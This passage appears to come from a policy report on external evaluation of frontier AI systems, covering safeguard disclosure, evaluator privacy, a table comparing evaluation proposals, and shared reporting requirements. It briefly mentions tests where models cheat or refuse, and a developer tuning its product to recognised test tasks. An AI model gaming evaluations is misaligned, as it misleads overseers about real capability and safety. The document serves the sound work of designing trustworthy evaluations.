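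The last objection is that disclosing safeguards helps attackers. This is a good reason not to publish a monitor's rules, but evaluators can test a monitor without seeing them. Many tests require only the live product, confirmation that the safeguards are on, and notice when the safeguards change. Evaluators who need to see the details can report the result and withhold the method. The AI Evaluator Forum accepts redactions for security and public safety, and OpenAI makes its own reporting requirements subject to confidentiality.

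Some risk remains because each additional person who knows how a safeguard works could leak the details. This is a reason to give the deepest access to only a few embedded evaluators, although other researchers then can't check their work.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that an evaluation is hard to trust if the evaluators have no privacy of their own. A developer that can read the test tasks as they pass through its servers could adjust the product to handle them, and the next result would overstate how well the product works for ordinary users.

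### Where the proposals overlap

| Proposal | What it requires | Of whom | Force | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex baseline | At least one baseline run through Codex | Evaluators measuring the capabilities of OpenAI's models | Request from the developer | Behaviour in use |
| Testing intended deployments | Tests across the range of planned architectures | Anyone testing a model's safety | One researcher's recommendation | Harnesses the developer didn't plan for |
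| International Network's best practice | Clear objectives, recorded settings, and realistic conditions where practical | Outside evaluators | Voluntary | Agents, safeguards and propensity |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Sound practice in choosing, running and reporting benchmarks | Developers, deployers and outside evaluators | Voluntary draft | Anything other than automated benchmarks |
| EU Code, Appendix 3 | Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility | Companies that sign the Code | Commitment linked to the AI Act | A definition of appropriate access for outsiders |
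| Frontier Model Forum's report | Outside assessments where appropriate | Member companies | Account of members' practice | Cases in which an assessment is compulsory |
| Letter on embedded evaluators | Independence, freedom to publish, and access like a senior employee's | All frontier AI companies | Public letter | The choice of harness |
| Apollo's principles | Tests that verify or falsify the developer's safety claims | Developers and embedded evaluators | Proposal from an evaluator | Risks other than loss of control |

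The proposals about access and the proposals about testing hardly overlap, because they address different people. Companies control the access, and evaluators design the tests. Among the proposals about testing, the common ground comes down to four requirements:

1. State what the test is meant to show, and about whose use of the system. ISED gives typical users, power users and malicious users as examples.
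2. Record what was tested, including the model, the settings that shaped the result and whether the safeguards were on.
3. Explain how closely the test conditions resemble the use that the claim is about.
4. Read the logs for cheating, refusals and other faults, and report how they affected the score.

These are mostly requirements for a report. The institutes haven't agreed on a report template, and AISI lists how flexible one should be as an open question for the network. The requirements don't include running the agent in its production harness, because only OpenAI and Gringras ask for anything like that, and OpenAI asks for it only in capability tests of its own models. A bare-model test could therefore meet all four requirements if its report stated that the product's users never access the model that way.
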